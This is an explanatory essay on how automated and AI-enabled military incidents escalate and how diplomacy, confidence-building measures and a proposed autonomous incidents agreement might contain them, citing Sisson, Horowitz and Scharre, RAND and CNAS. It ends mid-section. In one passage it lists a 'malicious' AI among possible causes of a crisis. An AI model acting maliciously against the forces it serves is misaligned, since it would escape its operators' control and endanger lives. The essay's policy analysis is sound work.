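# Containing automated military incidents without force, and whether debate changes the outcome

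## Automated military incidents and the time they leave for diplomacy

For decades, armed forces have used weapons that can fire without a person's order, mainly to protect ships and bases against missiles. Artificial intelligence (AI) now also helps to steer drones, pick out targets and recommend what a commander should do next. An automated military incident is a harmful or threatening act that a military system carried out or sped up without a new human decision. The first damage may be small, such as a lost drone or a holed patrol boat. The larger danger is that the other side interprets the act as an attack and responds with force, leading to further retaliation.

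Non-military containment uses political, diplomatic, legal or economic means, instead of force, to stop an incident from growing. These all take time, because somebody has to find out what happened, tell ministers, reach the other government and get a reply that both sides can accept. An exchange of fire between machines may be over in less than a minute, so whether diplomacy can play a part depends on when the longer intervals in the incident occur.

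### What the terms cover

An automated military incident can happen with or without AI. An article in The Forge, an online publication of the Australian defence department, distinguishes automated systems, which carry out pre-programmed tasks or follow remote commands, from autonomous systems, which use AI to choose targets and adapt. The best-known incidents involve older automation, such as the American Patriot air-defence system, which fired on friendly forces during the Iraq War. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Nathan Leys (2018) links those incidents to the training of the Patriot's operators, who had learned to trust the software when threats came too fast for humans to react.

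The loss of Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988 is a borderline case under the definition. The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the automated Aegis combat system, mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The Forge blames the misidentification on Aegis, but a person made the hurried decision to fire, with the system's display in front of him and despite conflicting data.

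Escalation is the growth of a conflict in intensity or extent. Richard Smoke, a Cold War scholar whose work The Forge uses, tied it to limits that both sides recognise. Even a small act escalates a conflict if it breaks such a limit, while a large act that respects the limit may not. Unwanted escalation can be accidental or inadvertent. Accidental escalation results from a malfunction, an error or an unauthorised act. Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately without meaning to escalate, but the other side treats the act as escalation.

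China's capture of an American underwater drone in 2016 shows how easily the inadvertent kind could arise. *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a summary from the American defence research organisation CNA, reports that China called the drone a hazard to navigation, while the United States called the seizure unlawful because the vehicle had sovereign immunity. People ordered the seizure, and AI had no part in the dispute, but the two governments had no shared rule on what taking an uncrewed vehicle meant.

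After an accident, a government must persuade the other side that nobody gave the order, but after an inadvertent step it cannot deny the order and has to explain what it intended. One incident may need both explanations. For example, a faulty sensor might cause one navy to fire, and a second navy might return fire in a way it considers modest and lawful but the first sees as the start of a battle.

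A third set of terms describes the place of people in all this. Leys takes over a scheme from Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, built around the "loop" of observing, deciding and acting:

- With a human in the loop, people select the targets and order the attack.
- With a human on the loop, the machine selects and attacks, and a supervisor can override it.
- With a human out of the loop, the machine selects and attacks without that supervision.

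The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that American warships carry as a last defence against missiles, shows how the categories overlap. A crew can set it to find and engage incoming missiles automatically, because they could lose the ship in the seconds it takes to ask permission. A sailor watching the console is formally on the loop, but he can do little when a missile is seconds away.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also considers the scheme misleading, because a system may have wide freedom over one part of a mission and none over another, and this division may shift during the mission. For containment, the useful test of human control is whether an informed person can authorise, stop or correct what the system does. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in unofficial US-China talks on military AI, warns that in many systems with a person nominally in or on the loop, that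 person's role has shrunk to formal approval, with little real opportunity to intervene.

### Four phases, and where diplomacy can enter

Sun was commenting on a model by Melanie Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. The paper came out of a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts from rival states) that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened since October 2019. Sisson divides what she calls an AI-powered military crisis into initiation, action, effect and response.

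**Initiation** refers to what causes an incident. Sisson lists three technical failures: an error in the AI model that engineers can identify; an error they cannot identify, because the model's workings are opaque or the AI itself is malicious; and interference from the natural world, including space, that distorts a signal the system relies on. She adds four kinds of government action. A government may disrupt the other side's systems by corrupting, distorting, denying or flooding them, or it may stop them from working altogether through a cyber or physical attack. Either act may be intentional, or it may be accidental or unauthorized.

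Non-military measures can help here only if they are in place beforehand. Colin Kahl, an American participant in the same dialogue, suggests that the two governments notify each other of exercises with AI-enabled forces, exchange their principles for testing such systems, and pledge that in peacetime encounters a person must authorise any use of weapons. Such agreed limits can affect only the first phase.

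**Action** is what the system does. Sisson points out that other states see both technical failures and government decisions as actions by a military platform, which causes much of the later difficulty. A radar operator who sees a missile in flight cannot tell from its track whether an admiral or a software fault launched it. Sun adds that many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional missions, so the observer may also be unable to tell which kind of attack has begun. If the action lasts only seconds, diplomats have no time to intervene during this phase. The government that owns the system can stop or recall it, if it built in the means. It can also send an incident notification, a message telling another state that a system has acted unexpectedly and what is being done about it.

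**Effect** is the harm: dead or injured civilians, damaged infrastructure, lost military equipment and environmental damage. Once harm has occurred, a government can offer rescue help, acknowledge that its system was involved and propose a joint review of the records. Kahl wants standard procedures for communicating when AI-enabled platforms cause unintended effects, so that officers do not have to work out what to say while casualties are still being reported.

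In the **response** phase, the harmed state may limit the damage at home, fight the forces it holds responsible, or retaliate more widely. It may also protest, demand an explanation, or impose penalties without using force, which offers the best opportunity for containment in the sequence. If it responds with its own AI-enabled forces, a new initiation phase can begin within the response, turning the linear model into a spiral.

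The model orders the possibilities but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Sisson writes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any such crisis, which Sun attributes to a lack of data on real failures of military AI. Sisson offers the model as a structure for dialogue, not as a prediction. Sun also doubts that machine failure alone explains many crises, which he thinks more often come from several actors misreading one another. This is encouraging for diplomats, because they can work on misreading if they have time.

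### The flash war argument

A flash war is a hypothetical exchange of attacks between automated systems that escalates faster than people can intervene. If such an exchange could grow into a general war, Sisson's fourth phase would end before any minister knew it had begun. This argument dates back to at least 2015, when an article in Defense One, an American military news site, compared military automation with a stock-market crash.

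1. Speed wins engagements, so each side hands more of its reactions to machines.
2. Each side keeps its systems secret, so neither can test its own against the other's.
3. When the systems meet, the output of one becomes the input of the other, and together they may behave in a way that no engineer on either side foresaw.
4. The exchange runs faster than a supervisor can understand it, let alone stop it.
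5. Nobody stands above both sides with the power to halt both at once.
6. A fault or a minor probe can therefore grow into fighting that neither government chose.

Leys provides most of the support for the third step. By playing against itself, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best player of the board game Go in 2017, developed strategies that experts found alien. Leys doubts that militaries can engineer their systems to avoid such surprises, because a more adaptable weapon would easily defeat a perfectly predictable one. Militaries also can't build up experience in the usual way, since what two navies learn from an encounter between this year's systems may not hold for the next generation.

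*Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, gives a more detailed version. Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, who have military, mathematical and financial backgrounds, explain in it why a machine might escalate at all. A system built to maximise the chance of winning may treat escalation as its best immediate move. Similarly, each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

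They also describe a slower way to reach the same outcome with people still in the loop. An AI system warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land between Poland and Lithuania, and offers several options for defence. The commander has only minutes, too little time to verify the report or consult the contingency plans, so he approves the option the system recommends. Human judgment has contributed very little, even though no machine has fired by itself.

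The conditions in steps one, two and five already exist to some degree. The argument depends mainly on steps three and four, which no war has yet tested. Their main empirical support comes from finance.

### What happened on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down on the day, fell steeply within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects their findings, the last of which they released on 30 September 2010. Trading algorithms following fixed rules, an older kind of automation, drove the event, and the military was not involved.

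The sequence began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. To hedge its investments, a firm set an algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts. The report's figures, as Mother Jones (2010) quotes them, show that the algorithm had sold about 35,000 by 2:45 p.m., for some $1.9 billion; at the same price, the whole order would have been worth about $4.1 billion. Over the same minutes, all "fundamental" sellers, traders who wanted to shed a position rather than pass contracts along, sold more than 80,000 contracts net. Fundamental buyers took about 50,000, which left about 30,000 without a lasting buyer. In the futures trade press, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling was 13 times, and the buying 10 times, the level of the same period on the three previous days.

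At 2:45:28 a Chicago Mercantile Exchange safeguard called Stop Logic paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds to prevent further cascading falls. During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and interest in buying grew. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and prices stabilised. The SEC (2010) slides for a joint meeting with the CFTC that May also date the rebound from this pause. Nobody can test what would have happened without the pause, so the claim that it turned the market rests on its timing and on the change in orders that the investigators saw.

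Two details fit the military analogy less well. First, the pause covered only one market. FOW reports that a second shortage of buyers began elsewhere at about the same time, while the original algorithm kept selling into a rising market until 2:51. Second, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought that five seconds had been enough that day but might be too short after a big news event. Traders who took stock during the pause in May 2010 found that nothing had happened to justify the prices on their screens, but officers who do the same after a clash at sea may find that sailors have died.

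### Why nobody can halt a war from the centre

All orders for the E-Mini pass through one exchange, which can stop every trader at once. No trader can refuse, and none gains an edge because they all stop together. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that markets have. Two navies answer to different governments, and each knows that if it stops firing, the other may use the lull to reload or move closer.

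Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose creating the missing authority by treaty. States would agree on a measure of escalation based on factors such as growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Every military AI system would carry a breaker tied to that measure. If the measure rose too fast, offensive systems on all sides would pause or scale back, while surveillance kept running so that commanders could follow events. They concede that an aggressor might reach its goals while staying below the threshold, and that a defender might lose ground during the pause, but they accept these risks to keep a skirmish from becoming a war.

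A government that has just lost a ship may not accept the breaker. Verification would also be difficult. Kahl observes that an outsider can hardly tell whether a drone or satellite uses AI software, and that the openness needed to check would expose each side to espionage. If inspectors cannot tell which systems contain AI, they also cannot tell which have a working breaker. The two sides would also have to get the same reading from the same measure during a fight, with damaged sensors and good reason to distrust each other's figures.

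Each government can still stop its own forces. Defense One used the phrase "human circuit breaker" for a person with the standing to do so, and gave an example from 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that something was wrong and did not alert his superiors. Oko was an older automated system, without AI in the present sense. One man was enough partly because no American forces were attacking. If two sets of machines had been exchanging fire, an officer in Petrov's position would have stopped only his own side's fire.

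### How long weapons take to arrive

The flash war argument assumes the speed of a financial market, where an order takes a fraction of a second to execute. Most weapons are slower. A cruise missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 18 kilometres a minute, so a launch from 100 kilometres away leaves the target five or six minutes to respond. A warship at 30 knots travels some 55 kilometres in an hour. After the first salvo, forces must reload, refuel and bring up more ships, and algorithms can't shorten the voyage much. Scharre, who has done more than most to spread the idea of flash wars, accepts much of this in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. In her summary of his view, logistics limit the speed of physical warfare, while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed.

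Only some kinds of fighting can therefore run at the pace the argument assumes: attacks on computer networks, combat at very short range, where a Phalanx has only seconds to respond, and the use of lasers and other directed-energy weapons, whose beams arrive instantly. Very fast missiles come close, since at six times the speed of sound they cover 100 kilometres in about 50 seconds. In each case the machines soon run out of targets within reach, and what they can destroy in that time is limited by what was already there.

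Automated incidents between nuclear powers carry higher stakes, but they can still leave time for diplomacy. Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the effect of AI on stability between nuclear powers depends fundamentally on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. A government that trusts those forces has less reason to act within minutes of an alarm.

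Those who worry about flash wars can reply that a fast exchange, even if it is not itself a war, can kill people, sink a ship or blind a satellite, and so set off a slower and larger crisis in which people make every decision, angrily and with poor information. This is a good reply, though it changes their argument. The shooting down of Flight 655 took minutes. Ayatollah Khomeini called it a massacre and urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America, and The Forge finds Iranian leaders still invoking it decades later. But it did not lead to a larger war, and Iran accepted the United Nations ceasefire resolution in its war with Iraq that same month.

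The response to an incident seems to depend heavily on whether anyone dies. The Forge reports wargames and surveys by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which officers tended to retaliate less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. But it also describes a temptation to take risks with, or against, uncrewed machines. According to The Forge, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in 2019 because it believed that attacking an uncrewed target would have few consequences, and the United States came within an hour of striking Iran.

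On this reading, a rapid automated incident starts the crisis, which then unfolds only as fast as ministers can make decisions and ships can move. This is more plausible than a war that machines fight and finish, and it leaves a role for diplomacy.

### RAND's wargame of 2020

There is little direct evidence of how people behave when they command automated military systems. Some of it comes from a wargame, an exercise in which people or models play decision-makers in an invented crisis. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study they call exploratory. The game simulated a conventional conflict between states with AI and autonomous forces. Players commanded both crewed and uncrewed systems and could decide, as part of the game, how much autonomy to give them.

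The players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve and commitment, much as a government might put bombers on alert. But a change in software may stay invisible until the system fires, while bombers on a runway show up in satellite pictures. A player who raises a patrol boat's autonomy to look determined makes it more likely to fire without orders, and the opponent may not have noticed the warning.

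In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, which is the finding most directly relevant to flash wars. Wong and colleagues use the term broadly, for unwanted escalation caused by machine speed and by the difference between machine decisions and human understanding. Some of it would count as accidental under the definitions above. They also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that an ally might not see replacing crews with machines as a weaker commitment.

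Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals on which deterrence depends, especially signals of de-escalation. They list this among the implications for deterrence, not among the insights from the game, which did not measure how often machines miss such signals. The expectation is plausible. A captain who turns his ship away and switches off his targeting radar hopes the other captain will see an offer to stop, but a program trained to find threats may register only a change of course.

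Because the wargame was a single exercise, it could not have measured rates. In a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said that a good game raises questions about what just happened and leads to insights nobody had thought of, which is a modest and fair description of the method. Critics in War on the Rocks, an American security journal, say that wargames differ from experiments because they have few runs, uncontrolled variables, and players with a bias toward action that real leaders do not share. That bias matters here because players who have come to play a war are more likely to end up in one.

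RAND's recommendations include games with further scenarios. Others have since tried to make the method more rigorous. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports crisis games run in 2023 as a randomised trial, on the ground that claims about AI and instability had gone largely untested. The 2020 game shows that machine speed can lead to escalation even with thoughtful people in charge, but not how likely this is in a real crisis.

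### An invented incident at sea

A worked example combines these speeds in a crisis between two states, North and South. The times are assumptions chosen to be reasonable. The crisis resembles the one in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compares the choices of 107 national security experts with those of language models. In that fictional scenario, the United States and China clash after an AI weapon misfires and kills Chinese personnel.

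A destroyer from North is sailing through a disputed strait with its defensive gun on automatic. Interference corrupts the navigation signal of an unarmed drone from South, and the drone's software turns it toward the ship. The gun's software classifies the drone as a missile. An uncrewed patrol boat from South is nearby, and its commanders have set it to return fire.

| Time after the first shot | What happens | Who can still change it |
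|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 seconds | The gun destroys the drone. The patrol boat fires rockets and kills six sailors. The gun sinks the boat. | Nobody, except through settings chosen beforehand |
| 1 to 10 minutes | No automated system has a target left in range. North's captain reports a missile attack; South's operators report an unprovoked shot at an unarmed drone. | Local commanders, under their standing orders |
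| 10 to 30 minutes | Naval headquarters on both sides alert ministers. A frigate from South, 40 kilometres away, asks for instructions. | Senior officers, and the staff of any crisis channel |
| 30 to 60 minutes | Ministers assemble, with two accounts that contradict each other. | Ministers and diplomats |
| After 60 minutes | Each government orders a strike, waits, or talks. | Both governments |

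The first row covers one round, which is a run of actions that machines carry out until they have no more targets, range or authority and somebody has to give a new order. Diplomats cannot intervene during the round, because no ambassador can telephone within 40 seconds and a minister already on the line would have nothing accurate to say. In Sisson's terms, initiation, action and effect have all happened by the end of the round, along with a first, automatic response. Anything that could have made the round less severe, such as a rule against automatic return fire in peacetime, had to be in place before the drone turned.

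The next round can't start without an order, and how long that takes depends less on the machines than on what South's frigate is allowed to do. Its missile would reach the destroyer in a little over two minutes. If the captain may fire on his own authority at a ship that has just sunk one of his navy's boats, the second round can begin at minute ten, well before ministers have met. If his orders are to hold fire, the gap lasts an hour or more. If the commanders had instead put the frigate's missiles on automatic as well, the first round would last about three minutes and involve two crewed ships, and ministers would meet knowing that far more people had died. They would still have the interval before the next round, but much less room for diplomacy.

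The time available for containment is therefore the interval between rounds. Its length depends on how much the machines are authorized to do on their own before they stop, and on how long local commanders will wait. A crisis channel is useful during that interval because two governments with opposite reports of the same 40 seconds need to compare them before either acts.

Two incidents have followed this pattern without AI. On 10 February 2018, according to The Forge, Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had flown in from Syria, then struck the base it came from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid. Israel responded with strikes on Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus, and the exchange continued until Russia intervened. In 2019, after the loss of the Global Hawk, President Trump ordered a strike on Iran but cancelled it less than an hour before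 it was due, concerned that it would be disproportionate and lead to further escalation. The United States instead launched cyber-attacks on Iranian radar and missile batteries. Uncrewed aircraft started both incidents, but people ordered the retaliation, and each order gave someone a chance to object. When a force delegates more of those orders to machines, each round of the exchange lasts longer and there are fewer pauses between rounds.

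## Agreeing rules before an incident happens

In the fictional clash between North and South, settings that officers had chosen beforehand determined everything that happened in the first 40 seconds. A government that wants such an exchange to be shorter or less deadly has to agree limits with the other side in advance. The usual tool is a confidence-building measure, such as notification or a code of conduct, which makes military behaviour easier to interpret. For autonomous systems, most proposals start from a 1972 naval agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that was designed to restrain human captains and pilots.

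### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped one another, their aircraft flew close past each other, and both sides made threatening movements at the other's ships. The United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The Federation of American Scientists records two rounds of talks, in October 1971 and May 1972, before the Secretary of the Navy, John Warner, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed at that month's Moscow summit. The agreement took effect the same day, 25 May 1972, according to the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*. Its main rules are practical:

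- Ships take steps to avoid collision, keep out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring in heavy traffic.
- Ships that manoeuvre near one another use accepted international signals, and they warn other vessels when submarines are exercising nearby.
- Crews do not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects toward them or shine lights on their bridges.
- Pilots approach ships and aircraft with caution, and do not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
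- Each government gives notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

A protocol of 1973 extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

The rules require a ship that watches another to stay far enough away to avoid "embarrassing or endangering" it, but the summary of the rules gives no minimum distance in metres. A captain can apply that phrase because he knows what would alarm him on the other bridge, but a programmer would need a number, and probably a different one for each combination of speed, weather and ship size.

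The navies exchange complaints and information about incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations meet once a year to review what has happened. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the naval historian David Winkler (2022) describes a hard test of this arrangement. In the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the landing ship USS Harlan County went to the Barents Sea to observe Soviet exercises. The Americans counted six violations in eight days and protested to the Soviet attaché. Two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May, but a legal adviser argued that the Soviets could then claim a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review existed for exactly this kind of complaint. The Americans went, declined the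 more extravagant hospitality, and raised the incidents, while their hosts kept reminding them that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In 1983 John Lehman, by then Secretary of the Navy, said that when some kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting and it stopped. The Soviets had also complained about how American aircraft joined up on their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures.

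Two years later Lehman said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He ran one of the two navies, so he had reason to praise the arrangement. The agreement also began during a general thaw in relations, which might have reduced harassment anyway. The practices that ended after a specific complaint are better evidence, as are the meetings that continued after the thaw ended. Later assessments are also favorable. *Preventing Dangerous Military Incidents in Peacetime* calls the agreement largely successful after more than four decades, though with deficiencies. A review of Winkler's book from Air University, the US Air Force's college system, concludes that navies can coordinate because of political tension as well as despite it.

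Violations of the 1972 agreement continued, but an incident on 12 February 1988 reflected a gap in its coverage more than a failure to observe it. Two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the USS Yorktown and the USS Caron in the Black Sea. The Americans were exercising what they considered a right of innocent passage through Soviet territorial waters, while the agreement dealt with the high seas. The two governments later closed the gap with a joint statement on innocent passage.

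The yearly meetings continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) reports one in Washington in July 2019, and a U.S. Navy picture (2021) shows the two heads of delegation signing in Moscow in May 2021. Writing after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Winkler thought the strain could justify withdrawing from the agreement, but that its negotiators had made it with such times in mind.

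### The gap between the United States and China

The United States has no equivalent agreement with China. Academics and naval officers have called for one, but Pedrozo (2012) notes that American officials consistently rejected the idea and thinks they were right. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that a Cold War instrument would define the relationship as hostile, that China's record in the South China Sea makes its promises doubtful, and that the international collision regulations already cover how ships should avoid each other.

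The two governments have looser arrangements instead. A 1998 consultative agreement gives their officers a forum, and a 2014 memorandum, supplemented in 2015, covers encounters between ships and between aircraft. Also in 2014, naval officials from around the Pacific adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which 21 countries have joined, including China, Russia and the United States. In a report from DVIDS, the American military's media service, a Pentagon spokesman described the code as guidelines with safety procedures, basic communications plans and manoeuvring instructions.

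These texts assume a crew. Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine commander, reviewed them for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. In *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), he explains that the definitions in the 2014 memorandum appear to exclude uncrewed warships. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by Founders Pledge, a charitable funder of the work, traces the problem to a chain of cross-references ending in the Law of the Sea Convention, which defines a warship as having a commanding officer and a crew under military discipline.

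The memorandum includes an instruction to commanders not to shine a laser at the other side's personnel, but no guidance on blinding a drone's camera or jamming its control link. An uncrewed vessel may also be unable to answer on the radio frequencies that the rules prescribe. *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, a Breaking Defense report on Shugart's work, gives another example, the duty to keep a lookout, which a crewless vessel cannot perform in the ordinary sense.

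The 1972 agreement has the same weakness. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it, and the drone was lost. Shugart writes that this would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The drone was remotely controlled, so people made the decisions on both sides.

### The proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement

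Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They presented it as an idea for discussion and didn't draft any articles, but their outline contains enough provisions for a negotiator to start from.

The agreement would cover military systems with some autonomy, especially in the air and at sea. Its rules would matter most in peacetime and in the tense period before a conflict, when rival states' forces operate near each other. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether the agreement should be legally binding, but they think states would need to write it down so that everyone knows what to expect.

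The central provision would govern how an autonomous system behaves when it meets another state's forces. It might set how close an uncrewed boat may come to a warship, or which way the boat turns when their courses cross. Horowitz and Scharre cite a precedent older than 1972: prize law, which governed captures at sea in wartime. Warships and privateers sailed beyond the reach of their governments, so the law settled in advance which ships they could attack, how ships should identify themselves, and what happened to cargo and crews. A drone that has lost its radio link is in a similar position, since it can only follow instructions written earlier.

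Ideally, breaking the rules would harm the state that broke them. The ban on refusing quarter works this way, because an army that kills those who surrender gives its enemy a reason to fight to the end. Rules for drones may not work this way. Before the First World War, prize law required warships to protect the crews of merchant ships, but a submarine that surfaced to comply exposed itself to attack. Ignoring the rule gave too great an advantage, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

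Governments could also agree to share information about planned deployments of autonomous systems in disputed areas. Their militaries could consult each other when questions arose, possibly through a hotline during an incident.

In the same paper, Horowitz and Scharre discuss marking as a separate measure, though it would fit naturally into the agreement. An uncrewed system could show its degree of autonomy with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast. They compare this to a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. An observer can see the missiles, but a light that means "autonomous" shows only that somebody switched it on. States would need good reasons to signal truthfully. They would also need to agree on what the levels of autonomy mean, which is difficult when a system can change modes during a mission. People have misunderstood automated systems they were operating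 themselves, and an observer on another ship knows much less. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal the other side trusts but misunderstands could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

If states don't agree on common rules, one state could announce its own, such as that its uncrewed vessels never fire first but will fire back. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that this "shoot-second" position could be stable if every state took it. But in the strait example, each side could claim to have shot second. North's gun mistook an unarmed drone for a missile, so North believed it was responding to an attack, and South's patrol boat then returned fire under its own rule. The position rules out deliberate first shots, but not shots fired because a machine misidentified its target.

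Agreed rules would give states predictability and a way to judge whether an act was intentional. If an uncrewed boat crosses a line that its owner has promised to respect, the other side can ask about a specific breach, and the owner can admit a fault without conceding that the conduct was hostile. In *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023), Lauren Kahn, then a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that states have no established protocol for responding to an accident involving an autonomous system and need one that offers a way out of an unwanted conflict. She wanted them to start while the technology was mature enough to matter and still open to influence.

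There has been at least some interest within China. Horowitz and Scharre cite Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military. In February 2020 he recommended confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and used the 1972 agreement as his example.

### What an outsider can check

The main obstacle is verification. As Colin Kahl describes, AI software can't be seen from outside, and inspecting it would expose secrets. Even a successful inspection might give little assurance, because the owner could load different software the next day.

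CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), the full study behind Shugart's article, recommends that negotiators apply this by basing rules on what another navy can observe. That includes a drone's position, speed and altitude, its lights and markings, its routine manoeuvres, the information it broadcasts and sometimes whether it carries weapons. Another navy cannot readily establish whether a person is steering, when the system will use lethal force, how many systems are in an area, or which of several owners of the same model is operating this one. Rules on these matters could create suspicion that does more harm than having no rule. The study therefore covers all uncrewed systems together, whether remote-controlled or autonomous.

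The study mentions that a navy may deliberately provoke an uncrewed system to see how it reacts. A published rule would help such a navy by showing it the limits in advance, so that it could operate just inside them.

China and the United States also disagree about what verification is for. According to the study, Chinese experts tend to think inspection favours the stronger side, and some believe the United States used it to gain an opening into Soviet society. China generally wants trust before inspection, while Western governments expect inspection to create trust. China also prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones.

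Kahl answers his own objection by arguing that steps that require little of either side are still possible without inspection. This is persuasive where neither side gains much by cheating. Drivers, for example, keep to one side of the road without checking each other's intentions, because a driver who cheats is likely to crash. The argument weakens as the advantage of cheating grows, so each step needs to be examined separately.

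### The cheaper steps compared

| Measure | Main cost | Who could check it | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of exercises with autonomous systems | Reveals time and place, and ties planners to a schedule | Foreign ships, aircraft and satellites, though they cannot see the degree of autonomy | The other side mistakes a drill for an attack |
| Zones closed to autonomous or armed uncrewed systems | Less presence in disputed waters, and an apparent concession on sovereignty | Patrols and radar, if they detect the intruder | Machines meet unexpectedly in a crowded or contested area |
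| Human authorisation of fire in routine encounters | Slower defence, and reliance on a communications link | Nobody outside the owning force | Software misidentifies a target or returns fire automatically |
| Exchange of testing procedures | May help a rival field better weapons | Experts can read the procedures but cannot confirm that anyone follows them | Faults that proper testing would have found |
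| Incident reporting modelled on the Vienna Document | Public or diplomatic embarrassment, and some disclosure of faults | Other states, by comparing the report with their own sensor records | Suspicion after a malfunction |

Rules requiring advance notice have the best record. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that bilateral agreements to announce missile launches in advance have lasted and worked when they were modest and clearly defined. A missile launch is a single event that others can detect, so a false or missing notice is easy to expose. An exercise with autonomous boats is harder to define. If a notice rule applied only to AI-enabled forces, a government could avoid it by calling the boats remote-controlled, so a rule based on the number of uncrewed vessels would be more useful.

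Closed zones are politically difficult because machines are most likely to clash where governments disagree about ownership, and withdrawing a patrol there can look like giving up a claim. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expect zones to work best where states already recognise that a dispute exists and have some arrangement for keeping their forces apart. Shugart suggests a less restrictive version, in which the two militaries would define types of area beforehand and one or both could announce during a crisis that uncrewed systems there would be unarmed.

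Kahl's proposed pledge to require human authorisation in peacetime encounters most directly addresses the danger in the strait example, but it is also the hardest to check. Navies would insist on an exception for last-ditch guns such as the Phalanx, and that exception would have covered the error that caused the deaths. A stricter pledge would keep such guns off automatic during routine encounters unless a commander had independent reason to expect an attack. This would put the ship at somewhat greater risk, and the navy could not prove to anyone else that its guns were off automatic.

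Governments give up little by exchanging information about testing if they keep it general. The United States already encourages other countries to review the legality of new weapons without publishing its own reviews, and Horowitz and Scharre propose the same approach to test procedures. The drawback is that a rival that learned to test properly would have more effective weapons as well as safer ones. In peacetime, though, an erratic enemy drone seems a greater concern than a reliable one, since the reliable one will do what its government wants, and that government presumably does not want an accidental war.

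Under the Vienna Document, a set of political commitments, the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe exchange data on their forces, announce large exercises at least 42 days ahead and accept some inspections. Two of its procedures would suit autonomous systems. One asks states to report and clarify hazardous military incidents through a named point of contact. The other lets a state worried by unusual military activity request an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. In February 2022 Ukraine used this second procedure to ask about the Russian build-up on its border. Russia did not provide an explanation and invaded later that month. Neither AI nor automation caused that failure. A reporting system helps a government that wants to be understood, but a government preparing an attack will ignore it.

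The border between India and China is a more mixed example, again without AI. The two countries had several agreements to limit tension, but these did not prevent deadly clashes from 2020 onward. Soldiers fought largely with fists and clubs, however, and CNAS thinks the limits on weapons may have kept the death toll down. Both sides have since violated the agreements regularly. The study warns that one breach can weaken a whole set of measures, and that in a crisis a government may cite a violation as a reason to escalate.

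### The 2024 study and its South China Sea exercise

CNAS tested its proposals at a 2023 workshop in Washington before publishing them. The workshop included current and former American policymakers, military officers, diplomats, academics and AI experts. Founders Pledge had given $100,000 for the project, and another fund it advised gave the same amount. A participant from Founders Pledge later described the event.

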